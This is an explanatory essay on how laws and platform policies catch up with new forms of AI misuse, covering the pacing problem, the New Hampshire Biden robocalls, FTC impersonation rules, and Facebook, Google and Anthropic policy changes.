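# How rules catch up with new forms of AI abuse

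## The delay between a new abuse and a rule against it

A harmful use of a new technology usually appears some time before any written rule mentions it. Companies, trade bodies and governments then write rules at different speeds, and enforcement starts later still. Many recent cases involve artificial intelligence, including faked recordings of real people and automated accounts that pose as members of the public. The companies that run the services often write the first rules, since they can change their own terms without asking a parliament. Anyone who wants to shorten the delay needs to know how long each stage takes.

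### The terms

Suppose a caller uses software to copy someone's voice from a short recording, then phones that person's parents and begs for money. This is an *abuse tactic*, a repeatable way of using a technology to harm or deceive others. It has to be repeatable because people have little reason to write a rule against a trick that works only once. Most people would say that nobody should make such a call, and this kind of shared expectation is a *norm*, whether or not it is in any law. If the firm that makes the voice software forbids customers to imitate people without consent, and closes the accounts of those who do, it has a *platform rule*. AI developers call theirs a *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with their models. Several firms may also sign the same written commitments, called an *industry code*.

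Courts or police enforce *binding law*, also called hard law. *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (ASU News, 2021) lists legislation, regulations, executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances as examples. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines *soft law* as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. His paper *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples that include professional guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct. Organisations can adopt and revise soft law quickly, but they can also ignore it. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) points out that a voluntary technical standard becomes compulsory once domestic or international law incorporates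 it. Platform rules don't fit neatly into either category, because no legislature wrote them but the company can shut out a user who breaks them.

### Why rules come late

The usual name for the delay in law is the *pacing problem*, the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In one chapter, Marchant argues that technology is speeding up, citing exponential growth in computing power and DNA sequencing, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. Marchant also argues that lawmakers write as though the world will not change. The US Congress, for instance, tied deadlines and requirements for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard.

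Later writers have added causes of delay that faster procedure alone would not remove. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) stresses that officials often know much less about a product than the company selling it, and that digital services cross borders while regulators mostly work within them. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) adds that the risk of an AI system changes with its use. For example, a customer-service chatbot may be fairly harmless until somebody uses it for mental health advice.

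The *Collingridge dilemma* concerns the timing of control more than its speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life people can still control it, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the other half of the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then firms have invested and customers have built habits, so both will resist. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes remedies such as keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, platform rules have an advantage because companies can rewrite them quickly.

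*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, checks the dilemma against about four decades of experience with pollution, nuclear power, aviation and hazardous research, and finds it real but often manageable. For example, regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before making anyone clean them up, but then largely caught up. Technologies were easier to control when they caused harm in familiar ways, or when a small number of competent operators ran them. They were harder to control when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile product, or when one name covered a loose collection of techniques. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

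For a particular abuse tactic, though, the outlook is somewhat better than for AI as a whole. The voice call is fraud, and nobody needs to wait for evidence that fraud hurts people. What the software firm lacks at first is the knowledge that the calls are happening and how they work, which is a smaller gap than not knowing what a technology will do to society. The firm also keeps its power to close accounts however late it acts. (It loses that power if it has released an *open-weight model*, one that anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision.)

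Making rules quickly also carries risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as stuck between "reckless action", meaning regulation without enough facts, and "paralysis". It argues that laws aimed at a specific new technology are likely to do harm, partly because they give interested parties a chance to shape the rules in their favor. This objection is strongest for statutes, which are difficult to undo, but a hasty platform rule can also forbid the wrong thing.

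### The parts of the lag

The *norm-formation lag* is the time from a tactic's first documented use until most of the organisations able to stop it have published a rule against it. It has three parts. *Recognition* lasts from the first use until someone publicly identifies the tactic. *Drafting* lasts from then until the first organisation publishes a rule. *Spread* lasts from the first rule until most of the relevant organisations have one.

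In an invented example, ten firms sell voice software. A fraudster first uses the voice trick on 1 March, and a researcher describes it publicly on 20 April. The first firm bans it on 1 June. Others follow, and a majority have banned it once the sixth firm publishes its ban on 1 December.

| Part | From | To | Days | Days saved by halving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | 1 March | 20 April | 50 | 25 |
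| Drafting | 20 April | 1 June | 42 | 21 |
| Spread | 1 June | 1 December | 183 | about 91 |
| Whole lag | 1 March | 1 December | 275 | |

If the first firm doubled its policy staff and halved its drafting time, its 275-day delay would shrink by 21 days, or less than 8%. Halving the spread would shorten the delay by a third.

This arithmetic holds only if the other firms stay the same amount of time behind the leader. If they are all waiting for a law that takes effect on 1 December, an earlier first rule saves no time and only widens the gap between the first firm's rule and the last. Slower drafting could even save time overall if the extra weeks produced wording that nine competitors could copy.

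The lag also depends on how many firms have acted, not on how many people are still being harmed. If the firm that acted on 1 June had made the software behind four-fifths of the calls, most of the harm might stop six months before the lag ends. But the fraudsters might switch to a competitor's software the same day, in which case hardly any of the harm would stop.

*Enforcement delay* is the time from a rule's publication until there is evidence that someone applies it. Outsiders may have to gather that evidence by testing. This delay needs a separate count because each firm has its own, and it can overlap with the spread. If the leading firm closes its first account for voice fraud on 15 July, 44 days after its ban, those days fall inside the 183 days of spread, so adding them to the 275 days would count them twice. The sixth firm's delay does extend the total. If that firm publishes its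 rule on 1 December and first closes an account on 10 January, 40 days later, 315 days have passed since the tactic appeared.

### Why real lags are hard to measure

Real cases rarely have such clear dates, because investigators usually know only the first recorded use of a tactic. If a journalist later finds a voice call from 1 January, the recognition time in the example grows from 50 days to 109 and the whole lag from 275 to 334, although no firm acted any later. The true first use can be earlier than the recorded one but not later, so a measured recognition time is a minimum.

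An older rule may already cover a new tactic. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected policy pages, help pages and official blogs from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their existing content rules. Those remaining platforms still had no AI-specific rule years after the tools arrived, but there was arguably no delay where an existing rule applied, as a ban on harassment covers harassment with an AI-made picture from the first day. The wording of a rule alone can't settle whether it covers a new abuse, since broad wording does not always reach as far as its drafters hoped. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose drafters aimed for technology-neutral language but failed to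 foresee the disputes that home video recorders and streaming would bring.

The measured delay also depends on which rules a researcher counts. Some of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied extended old rules to AI content, some required labels, and some limited the money that creators could make from it. A researcher has to decide, for example, whether a rule requiring labels on cloned voices counts as a rule against voice fraud, and that decision can change the measured delay by months.

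The answer depends just as much on which organisations the researcher counts. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, studied Reddit, a discussion site whose communities (subreddits) write many of their own rules. They crawled the site in July 2023 and again in November 2024, and compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times. The number with a rule about AI had more than doubled. It still came to only 1.2% of them. Among subreddits that published any rules at all, the share in November 2024 was about 4%, and among the largest 1% of subreddits it was 17%. Someone who wanted to show rapid spread and someone who wanted to show almost none could both use this study honestly. (Many of the rules also express worries about quality and authenticity, which are not quite the same thing as abuse.)

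Cases that never became public are missing from the average, which distorts it in both directions. If a company notices a tactic and quietly blocks it within a week, no dataset records the case, and companies look slower than they are. If victims never report a tactic, or no one has yet written a rule against it, the delay has no end date and can't be averaged, so companies look faster than they are. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes the related point that institutions can respond quickly to the robot deployments they see and still lag badly if reports cover only a small share of them. Liu therefore wants to measure coverage as well as time, and to count a lag as over only when an enforceable obligation changes, a formal review takes place or people receive actual support, not when an institution makes a public statement.

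### What the measurements have established

Researchers have tested the claim that official procedure slows rules down more directly than any other part of the pacing problem. In the United States, a federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take public comments before it can issue the final one. Many legal scholars argue that extra requirements have slowed this process, which they call ossification. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the volume and speed of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covered all federal agencies since 1983 and found no indication that procedure systematically hampers them.

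That is better evidence than a collection of slow rules, for a reason that The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) explains. When a rule reviewed by the White House budget office takes years, the delay may come from the review, uncertainty about the policy, or a dispute inside the agency, and a single case can't show which. The article also cites a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, which found barely any association between budget-office review and the time a rule took.

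*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, proposes judging whether a rule took too long by relying on people who know the agencies' work, many of whom say that ossification causes serious problems. Such testimony is weak evidence about average durations, because people remember the rules that got stuck. It is better evidence about whether agencies work fast enough, which durations alone can't show, since an agency could work as fast as it did in 1960 and still be too slow for its job. The sociologist C. Wright Mills made a similar complaint in 1959 about theories of "cultural lag", that calling something late assumes a view of when it should have come.

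None of these studies measures the time between a new abuse and a common rule against it, so they cannot establish a typical delay for AI misuse or show whether there is a "growing gap". The studies of rulemaking cover what happens after an agency takes up a rule, so they offer evidence about drafting but little about how abuses are recognized or how rules spread. Lloyd and colleagues measured the spread of rules on one site, but without a starting date for any tactic. Gao and colleagues collected data at a single point in time.

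Single figures for the "regulatory lag" of AI need care because they depend on which legal response is counted and when the count starts. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Currie and colleagues recount that Italy temporarily banned it within months over privacy. By that measure, Europe took less than half a year. According to Liu, the European Union's AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, more than three and a half years after the launch, and its main requirements for one large group of high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, about five years after the launch. All of these counts start from the release of a product, whereas a count of the norm-formation lag would have to start from the first time somebody used the product to hurt someone.

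## Applying an existing rule to a new tactic

An existing rule may forbid a new tactic. If so, nobody has to draft a new rule, and enforcers can act on the first case they find. Checking whether the existing rule is enough takes some care, though, because a rule can describe a tactic exactly and still give nobody a practical way to stop it.

### Comparing wording, purpose and remedy

When a caller copies someone's voice and begs that person's parents for money, the *wording* of a rule fits if it describes what the caller did. A ban on obtaining money by deception therefore fits, but a ban on forging documents does not, however similar the trick feels. The *purpose* fits if the rule exists to prevent this kind of harm. Purpose helps settle doubtful wording, and a rule with the wrong purpose will probably not cover the next version of the tactic even if it covers this one.

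The *remedy* is what the enforcer can do about a breach. A court can jail the caller under a fraud law, but only if the police find them. The voice-software firm can close the caller's account the same day under its own terms, but it can't get the parents' money back.

This comparison also shows how much is missing from the existing rule. If the rule already covers the tactic and only the remedy is inadequate, lawmakers can add a penalty without debating again what to forbid.

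### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received an automated phone call (a robocall) in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had organised the calls and commissioned an acquaintance to make the voice with AI software. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was not involved.

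The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, applied an existing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans many kinds of call that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how an agency interprets a law, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". The ruling took effect immediately, without new legislation from Congress.

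Eighteen days is very quick for a federal agency, but the figure slightly overstates the FCC's speed. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, so its staff were already working on the question when Kramer's calls went out. Criminals had also been using cloned voices in phone fraud since at least 2019, so the FCC's response came more than four years after the first recorded case.

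The ruling may not have been necessary for these calls. Kramer's message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" covered it whether or not an AI voice is artificial. The ruling matters more for software that generates its replies during the call. Those replies are not prerecorded, and without the ruling a company could have argued that a voice modelled on a real person's is not artificial.

The 1991 law's wording fits these calls better than its purpose does. Congress wanted to protect people from calls they had not agreed to receive, whether or not the caller told the truth. A voter who had consented to automated calls from Kramer could not have complained under this part of the law that the president's voice was fake. If Kramer had hired a human mimic to call voters one at a time and read the same script, the ban on artificial voices would not have applied.

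### Fines, an acquittal and a Supreme Court case

The largest penalty came under a different law. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a 2010 law that forbids displaying a false number in order to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million because it had vouched for the displayed numbers without checking them properly. Neither penalty depended on whether the voice was AI-generated.

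New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Kramer had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure that either argument worked. But both arguments were about the wording of laws meant to stop people from tricking voters, a purpose that fitted the calls far better than that of the 1991 law.

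A week after the acquittal, the Supreme Court made the FCC's reading of the 1991 law less secure. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) concerned unwanted fax advertisements, which the law forbids sending to a "telephone facsimile machine". The FCC had decided in 2019 that this phrase excluded online services that receive faxes without a machine, and the lower courts had treated that decision as binding. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a district court hearing a lawsuit under the law must interpret it for itself, giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

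The same now applies to AI voices. The FCC's ruling still stands, and a judge would find it hard to justify deciding that a synthetic voice is not "artificial." But defendants can now argue that it isn't, and judges in different districts can reach different conclusions. This matters because the law relies heavily on private lawsuits. Someone who receives an illegal call can claim $500 for it, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so a company that makes a million calls has a strong incentive to dispute the meaning of "artificial."

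### How platforms extended their own rules

A company can extend its own rule to a new tactic more easily, since it wrote the rule, interprets it and enforces it. Most large social media platforms have done this with AI-generated content. Of the 40 platforms in the study by Gao and colleagues, 27 had explicit rules on such content, and 25 of those 27 applied their existing rules to it. The counts below overlap because most platforms took several approaches at once.

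| Approach to AI content | Platforms | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply existing content rules | 25 | SoundCloud's ban on impersonation mentions AI |
| Require, encourage or add labels | 18 | YouTube creators must disclose realistic synthetic media |
| Give users guidance or controls | 17 | Pixiv users can hide AI work in search results |
| Control the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok runs a final safety check before a user posts the output |
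| Limit earnings | 6 | Medium keeps AI writing out of its paid programme |
| Restrict AI content that breaks no other rule | 5 | Yelp bans reviews that people draft or revise with chatbots |

The usual method was to add a few words to an old rule. SoundCloud, for example, tells users not to impersonate another person "(including through artificial intelligence)". If SoundCloud deleted the words in parentheses, a user who impersonated someone with AI would still be breaking the rule. The extra words mainly save users and moderators from wondering whether the old rule still applies.

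Only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions differ. TikTok counts images, video and audio that machine learning has "generated or modified", while Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A photograph with an AI-made sky would therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but probably not on Pixiv.

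This hardly matters for a ban on impersonation, because the user has broken the rule either way. But it matters a great deal when using AI is itself the offence, as it is on Yelp and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans AI-written answers. Yet only two of the five platforms with AI-specific posting restrictions, Medium and Stack Overflow, are among the nine that define their terms.

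Gao and colleagues found that the five restrictions mostly concern quality and ownership, and they have little to do with abuse. Stack Overflow, for instance, reasons that people who wanted an AI answer could have asked an AI themselves. For fraud, harassment and fake nudes, the platforms relied almost entirely on existing rules, sometimes adding a sentence that named the new tactic. Reddit, for example, announced that its rules prohibit links to apps that make fake nude images of real people, as well as the images themselves.

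The platforms said much less about remedies. Eleven described what happens when AI content breaks an existing rule, such as removing the post or restricting the account. Five described how they detect such content, and two mentioned appeals. The rest may use their ordinary procedures, which would be reasonable for a rule that hasn't really changed, but those procedures don't always suit AI content. TikTok, for example, had users report unlabelled AI content under the same heading as harmful deepfakes, so a moderator could receive a harmless cartoon and a faked speech in the same queue.

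The study is a snapshot, so it doesn't show whether the 25 platforms extended their rules within weeks of the first abuse or years later, and some of the 13 without explicit rules may have added them since. It does show that by mid-2025 most of these platforms had chosen to extend an existing rule rather than write a new one.

### A rule that names no tool

Some existing rules already cover new AI tactics because they prohibit a type of deception regardless of the technology used. One example is the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Its section on government, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Impersonation of government prohibited* (2024), makes it a violation to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body or officer in the course of commerce. A similar ban covers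 impersonation of businesses. A scammer who claims to be from the tax office breaks the rule whether they use a cloned voice, a fake letterhead or neither.

The FTC wrote this rule because the old law's wording and purpose already covered this kind of impersonation, but its remedy was weak. When the FTC announced the rule, it noted that such impersonation had always violated the FTC Act. The rule allowed the agency to seek civil penalties and money for victims. According to Advertising Law Updates, a law firm's blog, the Supreme Court's earlier decision in *AMG Capital* had limited the agency's power to obtain money without such a rule.

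Even so, the process was slow. The FTC issued its first notice in December 2021, held a hearing in May 2023 and published the final rule on 1 March 2024, with effect from 1 April. This took more than two years, although the rule strengthened an existing prohibition and the FTC (2024) had identified no disputed issues of material fact.

The rule also has gaps unrelated to AI. Its definitions, also on CustomsMobile, limit "materially" to what is likely to affect a person's choices about goods or services. The Biden calls were about voting, so the rule would almost certainly not have covered them even if it had been in force. It also doesn't cover a caller who poses as somebody's grandchild, because a grandchild is neither a business nor a government.

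In February 2024 the FTC, citing voice cloning, proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover individuals. It held a hearing in January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline kept by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. A year later, the rule's definitions still covered only businesses and government. A caller who pretends to be someone's grandchild still commits fraud, but doesn't face the rule's penalties.

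In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation. Its concern is advertising. The agency says platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" when they sell space to impostors and then use software to find the people most likely to click.

Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* supports new duties for these platforms and gives an example that doesn't involve an AI voice. When the group searched Google for "passport application", the top sponsored result was a private company called Gov+, and the State Department's site appeared further down. Google's policy is to label such ads "Not a government website", but this one had no label. In a separate review, the group found that 120 of 141 registered passport couriers used deceptive marketing.

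The 2026 notice is an advance notice, the same early stage that the original rule reached in December 2021. If the FTC goes ahead and works at the same pace, it would publish a new rule around the end of 2028.

### Fair notice and the risk of reversal

One objection critics raise to stretching existing rules is that people should be able to learn from a rule's text what it forbids before anyone punishes them for it. This is a weak defence for a person who fakes the President's voice to mislead voters, but a much stronger one for businesses further from the harm, as the argument over the FTC's 2024 proposal showed. The agency had asked whether to make it unlawful for a firm, such as an AI platform, to supply goods or services when it knows or has "reason to know" that someone is using them for harmful impersonation.

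A company that sells voice software knows that some of its customers are probably crooks. In *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff thought it difficult to predict whether the FTC would decide that this gives the company reason to know about a particular fraud. Communications Daily (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association called the language vague and warned that it would deter innovation. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, wanted liability only for suppliers with actual knowledge. TechFreedom, a think tank, would also have covered suppliers who consciously avoid finding out, as the FTC's telemarketing rule does.

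On the other side, EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that suppliers often act as gatekeepers, and that romance scams could hardly run at their present scale without complicit dating sites. EPIC has a point that suppliers are well placed to limit scams. But a software firm still can't tell from this how closely it must watch its customers, and the trade groups were right to ask, even though they had an obvious interest in the answer. They were objecting to the wording of a proposed new rule, though, so writing a new rule won't necessarily give firms clearer notice of their duties than applying an existing one to a new tactic.

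The other complaint, that a court can throw out a stretched reading, also applies to new rules, although *McLaughlin* has made stretched readings easier to throw out. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* describes how the FTC expanded a 1973 rule on subscriptions into its 2024 "Click to Cancel" rule, which an appeals court struck down in July 2025 because of faulty procedure. The decision brought the narrow 1973 rule back into force, and the agency started again eight months later. The FTC lost a whole rulemaking, whereas an agency whose stretched reading is rejected still has the old text and has usually lost only a few weeks of drafting.

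Defenders of existing rules reply that these rules work immediately and apply whatever tool is used. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the broadest version of this case. It argues that general law on fraud, injury and contract is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions ("Fraud is still fraud"), and that legal change should be rare, modest and general. The Biden calls support this up to a point, because the FCC imposed its penalties under rules about false caller numbers, which apply to any voice.

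Not every old rule is general, though. The 1991 law names artificial voices and fax machines, and people have gone to court over whether newer equipment counts. The caller ID law has remained more useful because it describes a deception, but it would not have applied to Kramer if he had made the calls from his own number.

*Law Proofing the Future* would also leave judges to decide most questions about how far existing rules extend. It objects that agencies which find formal rulemaking too burdensome resort to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and accountable. A supporter of that view might welcome *McLaughlin* and be uneasy about the FCC's quick ruling. But relying on courts takes longer, because a court has to wait until somebody sues, and a district judge's answer does not bind judges in other districts. When a tactic spreads in weeks, it seems useful for an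 agency or company to announce promptly how it reads the existing rule, even if a court may later disagree. The announcement also addresses much of the complaint about notice, as SoundCloud did in four words.

Stretching an existing rule works best against the person who carries out the deception, and is much less useful for imposing duties on others. A ban on posing as a government officer can't be read to specify how a search engine should vet advertisers or what a voice-software firm should do about a suspicious customer. Somebody has to write those duties explicitly, as Congress did in the Take It Down Act when it required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

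## Writing a new rule from observed misuse

A company that finds its existing rules too vague usually writes a new one based on cases it has already caught. It detects a case, decides that the case belongs to a pattern, defines the forbidden act, then publishes and enforces the rule. When people find a way around the rule, the company repeats the process to revise it.

### From a case to a rule

For the voice-software firm, detection might mean noticing that a customer has cloned forty voices in a week and used each for a single message pleading for money. AI developers detect misuse partly with software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the first threat report from the developer of the Claude models, describes automated classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. It also describes tools that summarise large numbers of conversations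 so that investigators can look for patterns, and an intelligence team that searches for harms the routine checks miss.

The firm must then decide whether the forty voices are a pattern or one odd customer. Waiting for more cases would give it better evidence, but more people would be harmed in the meantime. It also has to rule out innocent explanations, since a film studio might clone forty voices too. Anthropic faced this problem with a customer who used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras. Some of the techniques had legitimate uses, and the purpose was clear only from the customer's activity as a whole.

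After drafting a new rule, a company publishes it, usually with some notice. Anthropic gave its users 31 days' notice of new rules in 2025 and 35 days in 2026. The notice period counts towards the enforcement delay.

Companies don't always take the steps in this order. Anthropic closed the accounts in every case in that first report months before it published any new wording. A company can also improve its detection without changing its public rules. In an August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described closing the account of someone who relied on Claude to build malware, then adding new methods for detecting malware. The public rules are often the slowest part of the process, and a company can act against someone it has caught before updating them.

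### Four ways to define the forbidden act

A rule can define an abuse by its content, the people who commit it, their behavior or the tool they use. Camille François, a researcher of online manipulation, set out the first three in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). The voice-software firm could try any of the four.

| Defined by | Possible rule | How it goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | No messages in which a relative begs for money | Callers switch to a fake message from the bank |
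| Actor | No service for members of a named gang | The gang signs up under new names, and others copy it |
| Behaviour | No imitating a real person to deceive a listener | Callers invent a lawyer who imitates nobody |
| Tool | No cloning from clips shorter than 30 seconds | Callers find longer clips |

Content rules are the easiest to apply because a moderator needs to see only the message. Actor rules let a company remove everything a group has posted, including the harmless material it uses to win trust, but somebody first has to prove who is behind the accounts. Behaviour rules tend to last longest but are harder to enforce, since the evidence of deception often lies outside the message. Tool rules are easy to write but become outdated fastest, partly because honest people start using the same tools.

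### Facebook and "coordinated inauthentic behavior"

Around the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran Facebook pages that posed as the work of Americans. Many of their posts about guns, immigration or police violence would have been acceptable if Americans had written them, so a rule about content would have missed them. In September 2017, Facebook announced that it had found about 470 connected accounts and pages, which had bought roughly $100,000 of advertising since June 2015. It could close them because it already banned fake accounts.

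In April 2018 Facebook removed more than 270 additional accounts and pages solely because the agency controlled them. Because that decision depended on who ran the accounts, it would not have stopped an imitator. By July Facebook was using a term based on behaviour, *coordinated inauthentic behavior*. In December its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, explained that the term meant groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. About three years passed between the first of those advertisements and the new term, although the ban on fake accounts applied throughout.

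The new definition spared Facebook from judging whether each post was true, and it worked equally well against operations from other countries. But it was not always clear what the definition covered. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok encouraged one another to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. They had coordinated, and they had misled the organisers about their plans. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek used this kind of case in Slate that summer to ask what Facebook's term meant.

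Facebook has revised the rule several times. In October 2019 it set its heaviest penalties for foreign and government operations, so a rule about behaviour again depended partly on who was responsible. It also began requiring that fake accounts be central to the operation. That requirement made the rule clearer but left out people who cause harm together under their real names, so in September 2021 Facebook announced a separate policy on "coordinated social harm". It first applied that policy to a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later reserved the original term for sophisticated operations that try to evade detection and covered cruder ones under a broader rule on inauthentic behaviour.

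### Google and "scaled content abuse"

Google long treated automatically generated text as spam if its purpose was to manipulate search rankings. When software produced mostly gibberish, whether a page was automatically generated was a good clue to its quality. Language models made that clue unreliable because a chatbot could help write a useful page, and low-paid writers could still produce bad pages in bulk. In February 2023 Google told site owners that appropriate use of AI did not break its rules.

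On 5 March 2024, Google replaced the old rule with a ban on *scaled content abuse*, which means producing many pages, by any method, mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google said it could no longer always tell whether content came purely from automation. The change came 461 days after the release of ChatGPT, but Google could already act against AI spam under the old rule. The new rule mainly settled mixed cases, such as a thousand generated pages that a person has lightly edited.

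Google now has to judge why pages were made instead of how, which isn't always easier. For example, ten thousand nearly identical pages about bus stops could be spam, or they could be a timetable with a page for each stop.

Google left this definition unchanged through 2025 but changed the guidance around it. In January 2025 it added scaled content abuse to the handbook for the contractors who rate its search results, naming generative AI as one way to commit it. Google had to revise a companion rule sooner. In March 2024 it had also banned "site reputation abuse", in which a well-regarded site hosts another company's pages so that they rank higher. The first version exempted pages that the host supervised closely. Google then had to argue with sites over how much supervision was enough, and in November 2024 it removed the exemption. A year later the European Commission opened an investigation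 into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under this rule.

### Anthropic's rules on hacking

Facebook could watch a network of accounts at work, but an AI developer mostly sees what people ask its model to do and may never learn what they did with the answers. Anthropic could not confirm that the attempted misuse had succeeded in three of the four cases it described in detail in its first threat report: the camera passwords, a recruitment scam, and malware built by a novice.

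The fourth was an influence-for-hire service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude helped write the posts and decided when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore what other people posted. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

Anthropic published the report on 23 April 2025, although its title refers to March. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited the report on 15 August, 114 days later, when it announced a new section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. The section took effect on 15 September, 145 days after the report was published.

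Anthropic already had a general ban on hacking during the 145 days it took to make that ban more explicit. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, forbade users to "gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks" or to generate content for malware. Both bans also appear in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect exactly two years before the new section and 586 days before the threat report.

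The extra detail still made a difference. The current section in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists acts such as building hidden remote-access tools and automating attacks on many systems, and it exempts security work that a system's owner has authorised. The 2024 policy had no such exemption, so a professional security tester could have read its ban on violating the security of "any" computer as a ban on authorised testing.

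| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware and unauthorised access | Banned | Banned | Banned, with a detailed list |
| Authorised security testing | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" | Banned by name | Not named | Building tools for it banned by name |
| Planting sources to sway AI answers | Not named | Not named | Banned by name |
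| Political campaigning | Banned for businesses | Banned | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
| Publishing automatically generated content | Not on a high-risk list | Human review and disclosure required | Off the high-risk list |

The third row shows that Anthropic used Facebook's phrase in 2023 but not in its June 2024 policy. The 2024 policy forbade people to create fake personas that mislead others about the origin of content, but a researcher who searched only for the phrase would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had lifted the ban.

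### The policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has been in force since 12 November. The company had announced it on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which refers to a threat report from the month before. State media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic acknowledged that it already banned this activity, but in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It has now gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns. (The section also covers bots that claim to be human, a subject on which social media platforms have older rules.)

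The new section bars users from influencing search engines or AI answers by planting sources that misrepresent their origin, authorship or independence. Suppose a mattress company builds ten review sites that look unconnected, and all ten recommend its mattress. A chatbot that searches the web may find ten sources in agreement and repeat their recommendation. Even if every statement about the mattress is accurate, the company has still deceived people by making the sites look independent.

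The older ban on misleading people about the origin of content probably covered those sites, but the company's marketing staff could easily have missed that. They are less likely to miss the new wording. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) covered it for search marketers within a day of the announcement. A general ban on deception would probably have attracted less of their attention.

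Anthropic loosened other rules at the same time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the 2025 version and found that Anthropic had removed a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". It had also taken automatically generated content for publication off the list of high-risk uses, so such content no longer needs human review and disclosure under that heading. These changes continue a shift that began in 2025, when Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content because users said it obstructed policy research and civic education.

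A publisher can now use Claude to run an openly automated news site without a person reviewing each article, but not to run ten sites that pretend to be independent of one another. Google made a similar change in 2024, shifting its focus from how content is produced to why. Voter targeting is a harder case, because a campaign can target people in ways they would find invasive without telling them anything false. Anthropic cited invasiveness as a reason for its narrower political rules in 2025. The current policy still has rules on privacy and manipulation, but it gives campaigns more freedom than before.

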